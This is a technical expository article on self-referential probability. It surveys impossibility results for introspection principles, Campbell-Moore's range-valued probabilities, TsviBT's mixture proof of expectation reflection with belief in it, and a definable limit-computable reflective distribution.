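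A single liar sentence of the usual kind would not be enough for this argument. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from a finite-dimensional ball to itself has a fixed point, so a continuous function without one has to act on infinitely many probabilities at once. The existence theorem for exact reflection does not contradict the sketch, because its proof treats two distributions as close if they nearly agree on finitely many sentences, whereas a uniform ε limits the error on every sentence.

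Christiano asked for someone to check this sketch and write it up, and he thought it might exclude only a slightly stronger principle than the one proposed. Another suggestion was to let ε depend on φ. The reply was that this might work, but that there was no obvious rule for choosing the errors. So the general principle has been proved impossible when the error is zero. There is a sketch of an impossibility proof when the error is small and uniform, and neither a construction nor a refutation when the error varies with the sentence.

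### What happens if introspection becomes an axiom

Reasoning outside the language, we can show that P(G) = 1 and that G is false if we read **P** as P. We cannot repeat this argument in T, because it relies on exact reflection, which is a fact about P and not an axiom of T. If we could, T would prove **P**(⌜G⌝) = 1 and refute G, so P would assign probability 1 to a sentence that T refutes.

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, study what happens when such principles do become axioms. "Type-free" means that the probability symbol applies to sentences that contain the symbol itself. Their basic theory, RKf, adds the following to a theory of the rational numbers:

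- **P** assigns every sentence a single value between 0 and 1.
- A mathematical sentence without **P** has probability 1 if and only if it holds.
- The probability of "not φ" is 1 minus the probability of φ.
- The probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability of "φ and ψ", and it is no lower than either of the two.
- *Necessitation*: if the theory proves φ, one may infer **P**(⌜φ⌝) = 1.

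Necessitation applies to everything the theory proves, including statements about **P**. Adding an axiom therefore makes **P** assign probability 1 to that axiom and all its consequences, so the axiom acts as both an outer and an inner principle.

Cieśliński and colleagues keep Necessitation but leave out the rule that φ holds whenever **P**(⌜φ⌝) = 1, on the grounds that even a rational agent can be certain of something that is not a necessary truth. With that rule, **P**(⌜G⌝) = 1 would imply G, and G implies that **P**(⌜G⌝) is below 1. The theory would therefore prove that **P**(⌜G⌝) is below 1, and so prove G. Necessitation would then give **P**(⌜G⌝) = 1, a contradiction.

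Here is what they found for six further principles, with code brackets omitted:

| Principle added to RKf as an axiom | Result |
|---|---|
| If **P**(φ) = 1, then **P**(**P**(φ) = 1) = 1 | Inconsistent |
| If **P**(**P**(φ) = 1) = 1, then **P**(φ) = 1 | Consistent |
| If **P**(φ) < 1, then **P**(**P**(φ) < 1) = 1 | Inconsistent |
| If **P**(**P**(φ) < 1) = 1, then **P**(φ) < 1 | Inconsistent |
| Every theorem of the enlarged theory has probability 1 | Inconsistent |
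| **P**(φ ∣ **P**(φ) = a) = a, whenever **P**(φ) = a has positive probability | Inconsistent |

The first principle is positive introspection for certainty, meaning that an agent who is certain of something is certain that she is. The proof again uses G. The theory proves that if **P**(⌜G⌝) = 1 then G is false, so by Necessitation **P** assigns this implication probability 1. Suppose that **P**(⌜G⌝) = 1. By introspection, **P** also assigns probability 1 to the statement that **P**(⌜G⌝) = 1, and so to the negation of G. Then **P**(⌜G⌝) = 0, which contradicts the supposition. So the theory proves that **P**(⌜G⌝) is below 1, which is equivalent to G. Since the theory proves G, Necessitation gives **P**(⌜G⌝) = 1, which contradicts what was just proved.

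The third principle fails by an argument close to step 1 of the impossibility proof. If **P**(⌜G⌝) were below 1, then by negative introspection that fact would have probability 1, and so would G. The theory therefore proves **P**(⌜G⌝) = 1, and hence the negation of G. By necessitation, that negation then has probability 1 and G has probability 0.

Under the second principle, which is consistent, an agent who is certain that she is certain of something is certain of it. She may still be certain of something without being certain that she is certain of it. To prove consistency, Cieśliński and colleagues use an interpretation in which every sentence has probability 0, 1/2 or 1.

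These inconsistency results do not rule out a distribution for which introspection happens to hold. Cieśliński and colleagues point this out for the first principle, because their proof applies Necessitation to a consequence of introspection, which is legitimate only if introspection is an axiom. The impossibility theorem about S, by contrast, assumes that the distribution is exactly reflective, and it rules out every positive probability for S, not just probability 1.

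The fifth principle concerns the probability of the theory's own theorems. Necessitation lets the theory infer, for each of its theorems, that the theorem has probability 1. But the theory cannot prove the general statement that all its theorems have probability 1. It proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, so with the general statement it could prove that 0 = 1 is not a theorem, and hence that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. So when we gave P the belief that **P** is coherent over T, it mattered that T was the theory without the added axiom.

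### The same-time version of van Fraassen's principle

The last row of the table is van Fraassen's Reflection with the later time set to the present. Liar sentences rule it out for any distribution over a self-referential language, although van Fraassen thought this part of his principle should be uncontroversial. In RKf, the same conflict yields a contradiction. G is false whenever **P**(⌜G⌝) = 1, so the principle requires that condition to have probability 0. Since the condition is equivalent to the negation of G, the theory proves that **P**(⌜G⌝) = 1. By Necessitation, the condition then has probability 1 as well as 0.

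A similar problem arises for the version about a later self. Suppose an agent expects no new evidence before tomorrow and is certain that her probabilities will stay the same. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that if her probabilities do stay the same, van Fraassen's principle rules out this certainty. Let G′ be equivalent to the claim that her probability for G′ tomorrow will be below 1. As before, the principle requires her to give probability 0 to the claim that her probability for G′ will be 1 tomorrow, so she gives G′ probability 1 today. By Necessitation, she is certain that she does. If she were also certain that nothing would change, she would be certain that her probability for G′ will be 1 tomorrow, which contradicts the probability of 0 she gives that claim. The same reasoning shows that she must give "nothing will change" probability 0, whether or not anything changes.

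The problem comes entirely from applying the principle to sentences like G′, which Spohn's restriction to external matters excludes. Unlike in the examples of drugs and forgetting, nothing is wrong with the agent's memory or judgement.

### Infinite additivity

Cieśliński and colleagues also consider a stronger theory, RKσ, which is about the real numbers. It adds an axiom requiring N-additivity, the limit condition that no exactly reflective distribution satisfies.

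RKσ is consistent but *ω-inconsistent*, meaning that for some property, it proves separately for each of 0, 1, 2, … that the number has the property, yet also proves that some whole number lacks it. No model with only the ordinary whole numbers can satisfy such a theory. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend RKf for studying further principles. RKf does have a model with only the ordinary whole numbers, and it proves no mathematical theorems beyond those of its underlying theory of rational numbers.

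### Giving some sentences a range of probabilities

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2015) argues that keeping G out of the language would exclude too many ordinary statements. A language with a strict hierarchy of probability symbols, or one that treats "the probability that" as an operator like "not", cannot easily express that Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something. Saying this requires quantifying over everything Billy might have an opinion about. A language that can do so with a probability predicate, and that also includes arithmetic, contains self-referential sentences.

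Ordinary circumstances can produce self-reference too. In her example, a candidate called Smith says that he has little confidence in anything the next Prime Minister says today. Unknown to Smith, he will be the next Prime Minister, so his remark is about itself. Whether the remark is problematic depends on who wins the election, so checking its grammar beforehand could not have ruled it out.

Campbell-Moore therefore keeps the sentences but does not require each of them to have a single probability. She adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which settles sentences in stages and leaves some unsettled. The starting point is a set of worlds, each with its own probabilities for being in the various worlds, much like the rows of a kernel. At each stage, one accepts or rejects sentences in each world by the following rules:

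- Facts about the world settle sentences that mention neither truth nor probability.
- Accept "φ is true" if φ has been accepted, and reject it if φ has been rejected.
- Accept "the probability of φ is at least r" if the worlds that accept φ already have total probability r or more.
- Reject that statement if the worlds that reject φ have total probability above 1 − r, since φ can then no longer reach r.
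- Accept "φ or ψ" if one of the two has been accepted, and reject it if both have been rejected.

Later stages never reverse a decision, so the procedure eventually reaches a point where applying the rules again changes nothing.

Suppose three worlds have probability 1/3 each, and φ is accepted in the first, rejected in the second and unsettled in the third. One can already accept that the probability of φ is at least 0.3 and reject that it is at least 0.7. Whether it is at least 0.5 remains unsettled, because that depends on the third world. If φ is never settled there, its probability is the range from 1/3 to 2/3.

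Ordinary sentences get exact values, as in Campbell-Moore's example of an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. The first stage settles the ball's colour in each world. In a world where the ball is blue, the sentence saying that the agent's probability for blue is 1/2 is accepted at the second stage, and the sentence saying that she is certain of this is accepted at the third.

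Let π be equivalent to "the probability of π is less than 1/2". The procedure can settle π only after settling it in enough worlds, so if it starts with nothing settled, it never settles π, and the probability of π ranges from 0 to 1.

After the procedure finishes, Campbell-Moore turns each world into a classical model by counting any statement "the probability of φ is at least r" as false if the procedure never accepted it. In the resulting model, the probability of π is not at least 1/2. A naive introspection principle would require the agent to be certain of this, but she is not, because the procedure never settled the statement.

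The restated principle conditions on "it is true that the probability is at least r" or "it is true that the probability is not at least r". Unsettled statements do not count as true, so the principle requires nothing of the agent in the case of π. It holds for every sentence, provided that in each world the agent is certain that her probabilities over worlds are what they are. In these models, the naive principle also holds for "at least r" and fails only for "not at least r". Campbell-Moore still prefers the truth predicate for both, because keeping only the instances that work would not be a systematic solution.

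Her models contain only the ordinary whole numbers. If the probabilities over worlds are countably additive, both ends of the ranges also satisfy the limit condition that exactly reflective distributions violate. So the proposal does not need infinitesimal errors.

It gives up coherence. Let λ be an ordinary liar sentence, equivalent to the claim that λ is not true. Neither λ nor its negation is ever accepted, so the lower probability of "λ or not λ" is 0 and the upper probability of "λ and not λ" is 1. No weighting of completions could produce these values, since every completion contains the disjunction and excludes the conjunction. The lower and upper probabilities instead obey the laws of weaker, three-valued logics.

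Campbell-Moore also gives axioms for the semantics. Her proof that they are complete, meaning that they yield every statement that follows in all such models, needs the *ω-rule*. This rule lets one conclude that all whole numbers have a property from infinitely many premises, one for each number, so a computer that checks finite proofs cannot apply it. For ordinary sentences the ranges shrink to single numbers and these limitations don't matter, but the construction does not give a single coherent distribution over the whole language.

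## Mixing distributions to get expectation reflection and belief in it

A distribution can satisfy expectation reflection and believe that it does, although an exactly reflective distribution cannot believe that it is exactly reflective. This answers Christiano's question about weaker principles. The proof is in *Existence of distributions that are expectation-reflective and know it*, which GreaterWrong (2015), a mirror of the LessWrong forum, lists under the username TsviBT and dates 10 December 2015.

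Like the 2013 draft, the post uses Kakutani's theorem. The new idea is to mix a distribution that believes in reflection with one that corrects the first one's errors. Below, F, G, H and J stand for functions that assign numbers to variables, not for sentences.

### Expectations in place of probabilities

An *expectation* over a theory is a function F that assigns a real number to every variable of the theory and meets two conditions:

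- If the theory proves that X lies between a and b, then F[X] lies between a and b.
- F[X + Y] = F[X] + F[Y].

These conditions play the same role that coherence plays for probabilities. To turn F into a distribution, we apply it to the *indicator* of each sentence φ, the variable that equals 1 if φ holds and 0 otherwise. The theory proves that the indicators of φ and not-φ add up to 1, so the values F assigns them also add up to 1. To turn a distribution into an F, we average each variable over the completions, as before.

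The two translations undo each other. Suppose that X lies between 0 and 1, and cut this range into n equal slices. If we replace X by the lower end of its slice, we lower it by at most 1/n. The two conditions therefore put F[X] between

Σ (k/n) × (probability that X is in the slice starting at k/n)

and the same sum plus 1/n. The average of X over the completions lies between the same two numbers. Since this holds for every n, F[X] equals the average.

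A theorem about expectations is therefore also a theorem about coherent distributions. TsviBT uses expectations because reflection statements then need only the symbol **E**, not a long formula defining expectations from probabilities. Here, **E**(⌜φ⌝) means the value of **E** for the indicator of the sentence φ, and "the probability of φ under F" means F's value for that indicator.

### A theory that tolerates wrong values of E

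The equation E[**E**(⌜X⌝)] = E[X] makes sense only if **E**(⌜X⌝) is itself a variable. The theory therefore has to prove that **E**(⌜X⌝) has exactly one value and that this value lies within some bounds.

The obvious choice is to give **E**(⌜X⌝) the same bounds as X. But the proof needs completions in which **E** takes values that no expectation could take, such as 2.5 for a variable that lies between 0 and 1. TsviBT therefore introduces pseudo-expectations. A *pseudo-expectation* J obeys the addition rule, but for a variable X with code number c and tightest proved bounds a and b, it only has to satisfy

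a − 2ᶜ(b − a) ≤ J[X] ≤ b + 2ᶜ(b − a).

If X lies between 0 and 1 and has code 3, J[X] can be anywhere from −8 to 9. If the theory proves the exact value of X, then b − a is 0 and J[X] must equal that value.

The base theory T comes in stages:

1. T₀ consists of ZFC and the statement that **E** assigns real numbers to some codes and obeys the addition rule wherever the values involved exist.
2. Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the statement that whenever Tₙ proves that X has exactly one value and that it lies between a and b, **E**(⌜X⌝) has exactly one value and lies within the looser bounds.
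3. T is the union of all the stages.

If X is a variable of Tₙ, then **E**(⌜X⌝) is a variable of Tₙ₊₁, and the expectation of that variable is a variable of Tₙ₊₂. We can therefore apply **E** as many times as we like in T.

The stages also avoid a problem with Gödel's second theorem. If Tₙ were inconsistent, it would prove both that some variable is exactly 0 and that it is exactly 1. The added statement allows no leeway when the bounds coincide, so **E** would have to give this variable both values. Tₙ₊₁ therefore proves that Tₙ is consistent. If a single theory made the same claim about its own proofs, it would prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do.

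For a similar reason, TsviBT requires T₀ to prove only true statements of arithmetic. If T₀ falsely proved that there is a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀, then T₁ would prove that **E** has contradictory values.

If we take the ordinary universe of sets and interpret **E** as any pseudo-expectation J, all the axioms of T are true. The proof is by induction. The axioms of T₀ are true because J obeys the addition rule. If the axioms of Tₙ are true, then so is everything Tₙ proves, including its bounds. J satisfies the looser version of these bounds by definition, so the new statement in Tₙ₊₁ is also true. The argument assumes that ZFC has such a standard model, which is a stronger assumption than that ZFC is consistent.

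### Reflective expectations, with or without the belief

Let *refl* be the statement that **E**(⌜**E**(⌜X⌝)⌝) is defined and equals **E**(⌜X⌝) for every variable X on which **E** is defined. This is the inner version of expectation reflection. An expectation F over T is *reflective* if it satisfies the outer version, F[**E**(⌜X⌝)] = F[X] for every variable X of T. Equivalently, F is reflective if refl is true when we read **E** as F.

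To find a reflective expectation, let G answer F if G expects **E** to behave like F:

G[**E**(⌜X⌝)] = F[X] for every variable X.

Every F has at least one answer G. F is itself an allowed reading of **E**, so T is consistent with a full description of F's values, and any completion of T that contains this description gives such a G. The condition is a list of linear equations, so the set of answers to each F is convex and the graph of the map from F to its answers is closed. By Kakutani's theorem, some F is an answer to itself, which makes it reflective.

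This does not guarantee that F believes refl. The same method even produces a reflective expectation that is certain it is not reflective. For this we also require that G give refl probability 0, and check that every F still has an answer:

- If F is not reflective, a completion that describes F contains the negation of refl.
- If F is reflective, take any expectation K that is not. The average of K and 2F − K is F. Neither is reflective, because F would otherwise be the average of a reflective and a non-reflective function. 2F − K may overshoot the bounds of a variable by up to their full width, but a pseudo-expectation may do that. An equal mixture of one completion that describes K and another that describes 2F − K therefore expects **E** to behave like F while giving refl probability 0.

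Belief in refl thus has to come from a separate condition in the proof.

### Asking for more confidence as F gets closer

We cannot require every answer G to give refl probability 1. If G did, the variables **E**(⌜X⌝) and **E**(⌜**E**(⌜X⌝)⌝) would have the same expectation under G. G's expectation of **E**(⌜Y⌝) is F[Y] for every variable Y, so the first expectation is F[X] and the second is F[**E**(⌜X⌝)]. F would therefore have to be reflective, and a non-reflective F would have no answer.

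TsviBT instead makes the required confidence depend on how far F is from being reflective. The distance between two expectations is

d(F, H) = Σ |F[X] − H[X]| / (2ᶜ(b − a)),

where the sum covers all variables X of T, with c, a and b as before, and leaves out those with a = b. Two expectations can differ by at most b − a on X, so each term is at most 1/2ᶜ. If code numbers start at 1, the total distance is never more than 1.

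Write d for the distance from F to the nearest reflective expectation. The reflective expectations form a compact set, so there is a nearest one, and d changes continuously with F. Now let G answer F if both of these conditions hold:

1. G[**E**(⌜X⌝)] = F[X] for every variable X.
2. G gives refl a probability of at least 1 − d.

Suppose some G answers itself. By the first condition, G is reflective, so its distance from the nearest reflective expectation is 0. The second condition then requires G to give refl a probability of at least 1 − 0 = 1. So G satisfies the outer principle and assigns probability 1 to the inner one.

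We still need to check Kakutani's conditions. The space of expectations over T is non-empty, convex and compact, like the space of coherent distributions. The answers to a fixed F form a convex set because mixing two answers preserves both the equations and the lower bound. The graph is closed because both sides of each condition vary continuously. The only difficult step is showing that every F has an answer.

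If F is reflective, we can read **E** as F in the ordinary universe of sets. Then T, refl and the description of F are all true, so some completion contains them all. Its expectation gives refl probability 1, as required when d = 0.

### The counterbalanced mixture

If F is not reflective, let H be a reflective expectation at the smallest distance d from F. There is an expectation G₁ over T that assigns probability 1 to refl and whose expectations about **E** match H. This gives the required confidence in refl, but the expectations about **E** are slightly wrong because they should match F.

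The remedy is to mix G₁ with an expectation G₂ that errs in the opposite direction. Give G₁ weight 1 − d and G₂ weight d, and let G₂ expect **E** to behave like some function J. The mixture expects **E** to behave like F if

(1 − d)H[X] + dJ[X] = F[X] for every X.

Solving for J gives

J = H + (F − H)/d.

So J starts from H and moves in the direction of F by 1/d times the difference between them. The small weight on G₂ exactly offsets this large step.

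Take a variable X between 0 and 1 with F[X] = 0.6 and H[X] = 0.5, and compare two values of d:

| Distance d | Weight and value for H | Weight and value for J | Expected value of **E**(⌜X⌝) | Confidence in refl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 on 0.5 | 0.2 on 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 on 0.5 | 0.05 on 2.5 | 0.475 + 0.125 = 0.6 | 0.95 |

In the second row, J gives X the value 2.5, which no expectation can do because T proves that X is at most 1. A theory that required **E** to respect the bounds of X would have no completion that describes J. G₂ is an ordinary expectation that is mistaken about **E**, and mixing it with G₁ still gives an ordinary expectation.

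The margin allowed to pseudo-expectations is exactly wide enough. The distance d is a sum that includes the term for X, so

d ≥ |F[X] − H[X]| / (2ᶜ(b − a)).

Rearranging this gives

|F[X] − H[X]| / d ≤ 2ᶜ(b − a).

The left side is the distance between J[X] and H[X]. Since H[X] lies between a and b, J[X] lies within the looser bounds. J also obeys the addition rule because F and H do, so it is a pseudo-expectation. This makes J an allowed reading of **E**, which guarantees a completion from which to build G₂.

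In the example, X alone contributes 0.1/2ᶜ to the distance. If X has code 1, it contributes 0.05, so a distance of 0.05 means that F and H agree on every other variable of positive width. J[X] is then 2.5, and the looser bounds are −2 and 3. A larger code allows a smaller distance and a larger J[X], but it also widens the looser bounds. With code 10, the distance can be as small as about 0.0001 and J[X] as high as 1024.5, while the looser upper bound is 1025. TsviBT describes the form of the looser bounds as an artifact of the distance.

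G₁ assigns refl probability 1, so the mixture assigns it at least 1 − d. J cannot be reflective, because F would then be an average of two reflective functions and so reflective itself. G₂ therefore assigns refl probability 0, and the mixture assigns it exactly 1 − d. Every F now has an answer, so by Kakutani's theorem there is an expectation that is an answer to itself.

### Why the mixture fails for exact reflection

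The mixture in the first row of the table has the correct average, but it puts weight 0.8 on the value 0.5, weight 0.2 on the value 1.0 and none near 0.6. If X is the indicator of a sentence, exact reflection of F would require all the weight to lie in every open interval around 0.6, such as the one from 0.59 to 0.61. Mixing cannot help, because a mixture meets this requirement only if both its components do.

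No other way of choosing G works either. Let F be a coherent distribution that is not exactly reflective. Then for some sentence φ and some interval from a to b around F(φ), F gives the statement a < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < b a probability below 1, say 0.9. Any G that exactly reflects F has to give probability 1 to both of these:

- **P**(⌜φ⌝) lies between a and b.
- **P** gives the statement "**P**(⌜φ⌝) lies between a and b" a probability between 0.85 and 0.95.

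By the inner principle for exact reflection, the first would imply that this probability is 1. G is therefore certain that the inner principle is false. This happens no matter how close F is to an exactly reflective distribution. At a distance of 0.05, the second condition would require a confidence of 0.95 when the only possible confidence is 0. The set of answers to F is empty, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

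An empty set of answers makes this method of proof fail, but it does not by itself rule out an exactly reflective distribution that believes in its own exact reflection, because a different proof might not need an answer for every F. The theorem in *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* rules out such a distribution.

### Adding further beliefs

The construction can make the distribution certain of facts besides refl. If a statement θ about **E** is true of every reflective expectation, then it is true when we read **E** as H, so we can choose G₁ to be certain of both refl and θ. We add the condition that G give θ a probability of at least 1 − d, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

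TsviBT's example for θ is the statement that **E** is an expectation over T. Adding θ helps because T alone allows **E** to be only a pseudo-expectation, and a distribution that believes only refl may leave open whether **E** satisfies the proved bounds. If the distribution also believes θ, it assigns probability 1 to **E** being coherent.

Such a distribution also gives probability 1 to the claim that it believes refl, apart from infinitesimal errors. By the outer principle, the expected value of **E**(⌜refl⌝) is the actual probability of refl, which is 1. If **E** is coherent, **E**(⌜refl⌝) is never above 1, so its expected value can be 1 only if, for every n, the distribution gives probability 1 to the statement that **E**(⌜refl⌝) exceeds 1 − 1/n. The same reasoning applies to any other sentence that has probability 1.

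### The liar again

Let λ be the liar with threshold 1/2, now written with **E**. Like the liar with threshold 0.3, it can pass the expectation test when exact reflection fails. For example, a distribution could put half its weight on completions where **E**(⌜λ⌝) is 1/4 and half on completions where it is 3/4. The probability of λ is then 1/2, which equals the average value of **E**(⌜λ⌝), 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4.

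But satisfying the outer principle for one sentence is easier than also believing refl. Consider a distribution that satisfies the outer principle and is certain both of refl and that **E** is coherent, and take one of its completions where **E**(⌜λ⌝) = 1/4. There, **E** gives probability 1/4 to λ, and so 3/4 to the statement that **E**(⌜λ⌝) is at least 1/2. Since **E** also rules out negative values, up to an infinitesimal, its expected value for **E**(⌜λ⌝) is at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Refl requires that expected value to be 1/4, so the distribution cannot give any weight to such completions.

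We can find the values that remain by writing q for **E**(⌜λ⌝). According to **E**, the value is below 1/2 with probability q and at least 1/2 with probability 1 − q. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the average is at least (1 − q)/2 and at most q/2 + (1 − q). Refl makes the average equal to q, so q lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The distribution is certain of this range, and by the outer principle **E** is also certain of it, up to an infinitesimal. We can therefore repeat the calculation with the smaller range:

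| Round | Lowest value of **E**(⌜λ⌝) | Highest value of **E**(⌜λ⌝) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| 3 | 7/15 | 8/15 |

The two ends converge to 1/2. For any margin, the distribution gives probability 1 to **E**(⌜λ⌝) being within that margin of 1/2. It gives λ itself probability 1/2, as exact reflection requires.

Gaifman's theorem explains why. If we treat each completion as a world and its **E** as that world's row of the kernel K, the outer principle means that the distribution is stationary. Refl means that the averaging condition also holds in each completion, that is, K² = K. The proof that compares two random draws uses only these two facts and the coherence of the rows, so it carries over from finite tables if we round away infinitesimal differences. Each row then assigns probability 1 to **E** being within any given positive margin of that row's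 own values. Each row is therefore an exactly reflective distribution, and the whole distribution is a mixture of such rows.

The mixture need not be exactly reflective. The sentence from the handstand case, which holds exactly when its own probability is at least 1/2, gives an example. Restricting the 2015 proof to expectations that give this sentence the value 1 produces a distribution that is certain of the sentence, and restricting it to those that give the value 0 produces one that is certain of its negation. An equal mixture of the two still satisfies the outer principle and believes refl. It gives the sentence probability 1/2, yet for any positive margin, it is certain that **E** gives the sentence a value within that margin of 0 or 1.

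Believing in expectation reflection is therefore a much stronger requirement on a distribution than satisfying it. A distribution that only satisfies it can be wrong about itself by any amount, as long as the errors cancel. That freedom largely disappears once the distribution is also certain of refl and of the coherence of **E**, leaving uncertainty about which exactly reflective row is the right one. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because refl concerns averages and can hold in a completion where the exact inner principle fails by an infinitesimal amount.

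### Which quantities the theorem covers

The theorem applies to the variables of T, including discontinuous functions of **E**, such as the indicator of λ, which Christiano's double expectation property does not cover. But TsviBT did not know how to characterise the full class of quantities for which the distribution's expectations are accurate.

Suppose a quantity depends only on the values of **E** for variables of a single stage Tₙ. The distribution reflects it accurately if it is defined for every pseudo-expectation over Tₙ and the same bounds hold for all of them. The distribution may not accurately reflect a quantity that depends on all of **E** if that quantity is undefined or unbounded whenever **E** is not a genuine expectation, because T cannot prove that **E** is genuine.

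Even a quantity as simple as 1/**E**(⌜X⌝), where X is a variable between 1 and 2, can fall outside the class. For a genuine expectation, it lies between 1/2 and 1. But a pseudo-expectation may give X the value 0, so T does not prove that the reciprocal exists, and the quantity is not a variable of T. We can repair it by setting it to 1 whenever **E**(⌜X⌝) lies outside the range from 1 to 2. If the distribution is certain that **E** is coherent, the repair changes the quantity only on a set of completions with probability 0. A quantity that uses infinitely many values of **E** at once may be harder to repair in a way that T can verify.

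The theorem is also about a symbol for expectations, whereas the 2013 draft has a symbol for probabilities. TsviBT thought the whole argument would carry over to a probability symbol **P** if the base theory could prove that expectations and coherent distributions correspond, but did not work this out in the post.

### How far to trust the proof

TsviBT warned that nobody had vetted the proof. Sam Eisenstat, who found the limit-computable distribution with TsviBT, had listened to an earlier version and pointed out a significant gap, and TsviBT published a repaired version. The post has no comments on GreaterWrong, and nobody seems to have published a check of the proof elsewhere.

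The counterbalancing follows from the formula for J by simple algebra. The base theory T needs the most scrutiny, because the proof requires every pseudo-expectation to be an allowed interpretation of **E** at every stage. A stronger T that proved more about **E** could exclude the J that the mixture requires.

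## Defining the distribution inside its own language

The existence proofs so far add a new symbol, **P** or **E**, to the language, and the axioms constrain it very little. Christiano asked whether, without the symbol, a formula of the original language L could define a distribution that is exactly reflective about that formula. In 2015 Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (the TsviBT of the expectation theorem) constructed one in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*.

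Let M be a formula of L that assigns a number to the code of each sentence, and write M(⌜φ⌝) for that number. M defines a distribution P if M(⌜φ⌝) really is P(φ) for every sentence φ of L. *Definable reflection* requires that P is coherent over the theory T, that M defines it, and that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < M(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1, for rational a and b.

Tarski's theorem does not forbid this, because P need not agree with truth. But P must give some true sentences of L a probability below 1. If it gave them all probability 1, the formula "M(x) = 1" would define truth in L, which the theorem rules out.

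### Why the fixed-point proof breaks down

The proof for the symbol **P** required, for each coherent P, some Q that reflects it, and interpreting **P** as P provided one. A formula can't be reinterpreted this way, because its definition fixes its meaning, and T may prove facts about its values that conflict with P.

The liar λ is now equivalent to M(⌜λ⌝) < 1/2. If T can work out the value of M(⌜λ⌝) and proves that it is 0.3, then T proves λ, so every coherent P gives λ probability 1. Any Q that reflects P must then give probability 1 to the statement that M(⌜λ⌝) is above 0.9, but T refutes that statement. Hence no coherent P has a Q that reflects it. The image set in the fixed-point argument is empty for every coherent P, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply. A proved value of 0.7 would cause the same failure, with T refuting λ instead of proving it.

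Nobody knows in advance which P will be the fixed point, so T must prove almost nothing about the values of the formula M. Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen ensure that T cannot rule out any finite set of values for M.

### Refute, then obey

A *finite behaviour* is a sentence that puts M's value for each of finitely many sentences of L in some open interval with rational endpoints. An example is "M(⌜φ₁⌝) is between 0.2 and 0.3, and M(⌜φ₂⌝) is between 0.8 and 0.9". The values don't have to make sense as probabilities, so φ₁ could be a theorem and φ₂ its negation.

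The definition of M has two steps:

1. Go through the proofs of T in a fixed order and look for one that refutes a finite behaviour. If there is one, take the first and do exactly what it rules out: give each listed sentence a value in its interval, and give every other sentence 0.
2. If there is no such proof, output the values of a distribution that reflects itself in M.

The diagonal lemma allows M to appear in its own definition, much as a programmer can write a program that uses its own source code.

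If T is consistent, step 1 never finds anything. Suppose it did, and the first refutation in the list refutes the behaviour s. Only finitely many proofs come before it, so T can prove, case by case, that this refutation is the first. By the definition of M, T can then prove that M does what s describes, so T proves s. But T also refutes s, so T is inconsistent.

If T's theorems are all true, a shorter argument works. T would have refuted s, yet s would be true because M obeys it, which is impossible. The longer argument requires only that T be consistent, and every construction needs that because an inconsistent theory has no coherent distributions.

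The post compares step 1 to the "chicken step" in modal decision theory, a theory of agents that choose by searching for proofs about their own actions. In the chicken step, the agent takes any action that it can prove it will not take. If its proof system is consistent, no such proof exists, so the agent never takes an action because of this rule.

Given step 1, the fixed-point argument works. Each coherent P determines a list of the sentences a < M(⌜φ⌝) < b for which a < P(φ) < b. As before, a contradiction between T and this list would use only finitely many of its sentences. Together these amount to one finite behaviour, and T refutes no finite behaviour. T is therefore consistent with the whole list, and any completion that contains T and the list gives a Q that reflects P. Kakutani's other conditions hold as before, so some P reflects itself in M.

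### Choosing one fixed point

Step 2 has to output a single distribution, but there may be many fixed points. The first version of the construction takes the least one, based on a fixed ordering of the sentences of L. It keeps the fixed points that assign the lowest probability to the first sentence, then among those keeps the ones that assign the lowest probability to the second, and so on. A least fixed point exists because the set of fixed points is compact.

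The handstand sentence H, rewritten so that it holds exactly when M(⌜H⌝) is at least 1/2, can have probability 0, 1/2 or 1 in a fixed point. If H comes first in the list, this rule gives it probability 0. A different ordering might lead to a different value, so the choice is a convention and is not evidence about which value is reasonable.

This completes a definition if L can express it. The language of set theory can, and ZFC works as T. But the definition requires a search through an enormous set of distributions, and nobody could use it to calculate probabilities. The second version replaces the search with a procedure that needs only a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers any question of the form "does this program ever stop?"

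In step 1, we ask the oracle one question, whether the search for a refutation ever stops. If it does, we can run the search and read off the values. In step 2, we define an auxiliary theory U with a symbol **P** and axioms stating that **P** is coherent over T and reflects itself in M. The symbol is used only in the construction and does not appear as an uninterpreted term in L or in the finished formula M. U is consistent because a fixed point exists and **P** can be interpreted as that fixed point. We then complete U one sentence at a time, accepting each sentence that is consistent with U and the sentences accepted so far. For each decision, we ask the oracle one question, whether a program that searches for a contradiction ever stops.

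The completion contains statements such as 0.61 < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < 0.62, but these intervals don't always determine P(φ) directly, because they may have no real number in common. If **P**(⌜φ⌝) is infinitesimal, the completion places it between 0 and 1/n for every n, and no real number lies in all of those open intervals. The procedure therefore looks for four rationals a < c < d < b, with b − a as small as the user requires, such that the completion places **P**(⌜φ⌝) between c and d, and it outputs the wider interval from a to b. The wider intervals have exactly one real number in common, which is the standard part of **P**(⌜φ⌝) (0 in the infinitesimal case), and P(φ) is this number.

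Rounding to standard parts could in principle have spoiled coherence or reflection, but it doesn't:

- In the completion, **P** of φ is exactly the sum of **P** of "φ and ψ" and **P** of "φ and not-ψ". After rounding, the two sides differ by less than any positive rational, and since they are ordinary real numbers they are equal.
- If a < P(φ) < b, then **P**(⌜φ⌝) is also strictly between a and b, because it differs from P(φ) by at most an infinitesimal. By the axioms of U, **P** gives probability 1 to the statement a < M(⌜φ⌝) < b, and hence P does too.

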